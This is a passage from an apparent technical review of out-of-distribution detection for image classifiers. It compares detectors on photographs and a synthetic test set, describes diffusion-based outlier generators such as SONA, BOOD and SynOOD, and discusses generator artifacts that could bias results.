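| KNN | +6.64 | +3.30 | −2.18 | +1.71 |
| DICE | +4.52 | +2.96 | −1.29 | −0.13 |
| ASH | +5.56 | +3.52 | −1.73 | +0.75 |
| GradNorm | +1.27 | +2.85 | −0.56 | −0.72 |
| RankFeat | +0.79 | +0.91 | +0.83 | −1.03 |

On photographs, most detectors improve greatly as the content becomes less familiar. The MSP gains about 39 points between the lowest and highest semantic grades. A correct detector should show part of that rise, because many images in the lowest grade contain familiar objects and ought to be accepted. KNN has the steepest slope, perhaps partly because the grades are based on distances to nearby training images.

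GradNorm gains only about nine points over the same range. Long and colleagues suggest that GradNorm and RankFeat respond to low-level features that CLIP doesn't capture. On Syn-IS, however, GradNorm's semantic slope is larger than the MSP's. The result also depends on the metric, since by FPR@95 GradNorm is one of the two least sensitive detectors on both sets. GradNorm therefore appears to rely less on content in ImageNet-21k photographs, but these results don't establish that as a general property.

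GradNorm's overall performance also dropped on Syn-IS, because it tends to flag images whose class probabilities are spread evenly. Photographs that show several objects often have this property, but each Syn-IS prompt names one object, so the image is likely to contain just one. Some of GradNorm's success on photographs may therefore come from detecting cluttered scenes.

A larger covariate shift makes OoD photographs harder to detect for seven of the eight detectors, but it makes Syn-IS images easier to detect for five. Across the full range of shift on Syn-IS, the Mahalanobis detector gains about 20 points, KNN about 12 and the MSP less than two. The proposed explanation is that a moderate change of style only obscures the object, while an extreme one, such as a papercut style, itself looks unfamiliar. This fits the earlier finding that many detectors score cartoons of known classes as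 less familiar than photographs of new classes.

### Images made to train detectors

Most generators in this field make outliers for training detectors, which are then tested on real photographs. Dream-OOD, an early example, samples points from low-probability regions of a feature space aligned with class names and uses Stable Diffusion to turn them into images. Later methods try to generate outliers closer to the training images.

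SONA, by Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, starts from a training photograph, such as one of a barn. It adds a random amount of noise and then removes it while steering the picture towards a new object, such as an airliner. For a word $c$, let $\psi(c)$ be the difference between the noise estimates with and without it. Positions where $\psi$ is large matter most for the object, and those where it is small belong mostly to the background. The guidance is

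$$\Delta = -M_S \odot \psi(\text{barn}) + M_N \odot \psi(\text{barn}) + M'_S \odot \psi(\text{airliner}),$$

where $M_S$ selects the positions that matter most for "barn" and $M_N$ those that matter least. $M'_S$ selects the positions that matter most for "airliner", except any in $M_N$. The three terms erase the barn, preserve its surroundings and add the airliner. Training combines outlier exposure with a further loss that separates the features of the result from those of the original photograph.

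Preserving the surroundings accounts for much of the benefit. With ImageNet-200 as the ID data, the near-OoD AUROC was 88.38% with the second term and 84.56% without it. When Yoon and colleagues applied the same guidance to the whole image, the AUROC was 82.85%.

BOOD, by Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, looks for the border between classes. It first trains an image encoder whose features match CLIP's vectors for the class names. It then selects the training images whose features need the fewest small steps to change the predicted class, and moves each feature $z$ by

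$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_z \, \ell(f(z), y)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\ell$ the classifier's loss and $y$ the original label. Once the prediction changes, BOOD takes two more steps and passes the new vector to Stable Diffusion in place of the class name.

*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents SynOOD, which uses a multimodal language model to list what a photograph contains besides its main subject. For a photograph of a panda, the list might include bamboo, leaves and a railing. A diffusion model then redraws the picture with this list as its prompt, gradually replacing the panda with the listed things. SynOOD adjusts the starting noise using the gradient of an energy score from a ResNet-50, and three rounds of adjustment are enough. It then uses the resulting images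 to fine-tune a CLIP detector based on negative labels.

The table gives the average AUROC on near-OoD sets of real photographs.

| Generator | ID data | Compared with | Near-OoD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SONA | ImageNet-200 | Energy score, no outliers | 82.50 → 88.38% |
| SONA | ImageNet-1k | Energy score, no outliers | 75.89 → 85.32% |
| SONA | CIFAR-100 | Energy score, no outliers | 82.76 → 84.07% |
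| BOOD | ImageNet-100 | Dream-OOD | 82.14 → 85.32% |
| SynOOD | ImageNet-1k | NegLabel | 75.47 → 77.55% |

The three generators can't be ranked by these gains, because the classifiers, ID classes and comparisons all differ. The evidence is strongest for SONA, which made a large improvement on both ImageNet tests. On ImageNet-200 it beat outlier exposure with real photographs of the other 800 ImageNet-1k classes, which reached 84.84%. SONA took its new object names from those 800 classes, but it still reached 87.33% with prompts from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images.

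BOOD's near-OoD gain comes almost entirely from SSB-hard, where the AUROC rose from 74.77% to 80.82%. On NINCO it rose by only 0.31 points. Liao and colleagues emphasize much larger gains on house numbers, scenes and textures, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data.

SynOOD also improved detection more on far OoD, where the FPR@95 fell from 25.73% to 17.11%, than on near OoD, where it fell from 74.74% to 71.68%. Its near-OoD AUROC remained below the 78.97% to 82.16% that Li and colleagues list for detectors whose classifiers had trained on all of ImageNet-1k. The comparison is rough, because SynOOD used 50,000 of those images and the listed results come from OpenOOD, whose near group doesn't include ImageNet-O.

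Diffusion outliers don't always help. On ImageNet-200, Dream-OOD's near-OoD AUROC was 80.62%, about two points lower than the energy score achieved without any outliers.

### When the picture doesn't match its label

An ablation of BOOD shows how badly detection can fail when most of the supposed outliers show familiar classes. Liao and colleagues decoded the selected features without moving them across the border and trained the detector on the resulting images as outliers. These images should still have shown the training classes. The average AUROC was 7.83%, apparently because the detector had learned to reject the familiar classes.

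Moving a feature across the border between two training classes doesn't guarantee that it is out-of-distribution either, because the other class lies on the far side. Liao and colleagues warn that too many steps can make a feature in-distribution again.

Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024), in *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that random Dream-OOD images for CIFAR-100 bore little resemblance to the classes they were based on. Their own generator, NCIS, searches for the text vector that best reproduces each training image and then samples unusual vectors nearby. Its outliers include a leopard-print boot generated from the class "leopard" and a green clay hamster. The boot is clearly OoD for a classifier trained on leopards but not boots. The clay hamster is harder to label, since someone could reasonably call it a hamster in an unusual material,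 which would make it a shifted sample.

### Traces of the generator

Six of the eight detectors had a smaller semantic slope on Syn-IS than on photographs, because they did better on its lowest semantic grades. Long and colleagues suspect that the detectors partly recognized patterns left by the generator. This is plausible, especially because Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that some detectors flag generated images of known classes. But Syn-IS also differs from the photographs in its styles and in how its grades were set, so the comparison doesn't isolate the generator's effect.

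Doorenbos and colleagues provide stronger evidence that detectors pick up traces of image processing. They trained detectors for CIFAR-100 on synthetic outliers and changed only how they shrank those outliers. The mean FPR@95 over five real OoD sets was 48.8% with the nearest-neighbour method, which copies single pixels, and 33.5% with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels. That 15-point difference is larger than the gain from either of their two main innovations. Choosing between the two methods at random during training lowered the error of their full system from 18.6% to 12.8%.

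Performance dropped when training and test images were resized differently. The paper interprets this as a sign that detectors rely more on low-level statistics than on content. Large gains on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, including BOOD's, therefore need to be checked to make sure both methods being compared resized their outliers in the same way.

### Training and testing with the same generator

A detector such as SONA is trained with real photographs as in-distribution examples and generated pictures as outliers. It can lower its loss by learning to tell generated pictures from real ones, regardless of what they show. This shortcut does not help on real test photographs, so the gains there must come from something else. However, the detector could score excellently on a test set from the same generator without being able to recognize new classes.

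No one seems to have published a measurement of this advantage. SONA, BOOD, SynOOD and NCIS all use versions of Stable Diffusion, and Syn-IS comes from the same family. Traces may differ between versions, so the advantage could account for anything from none to most of the score. One could measure it by training two detectors, each on outliers from a different, unrelated generator, and testing both on new images from each generator.

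A test set could remove most of the problem by also generating its ID images with the same model and styles as the OoD images, because a trace shared by both halves can't help a detector separate them. The ID images would then be shifted samples, so the test set would belong with the full-spectrum tests. Someone would still have to check a random sample of the images for wrong labels.
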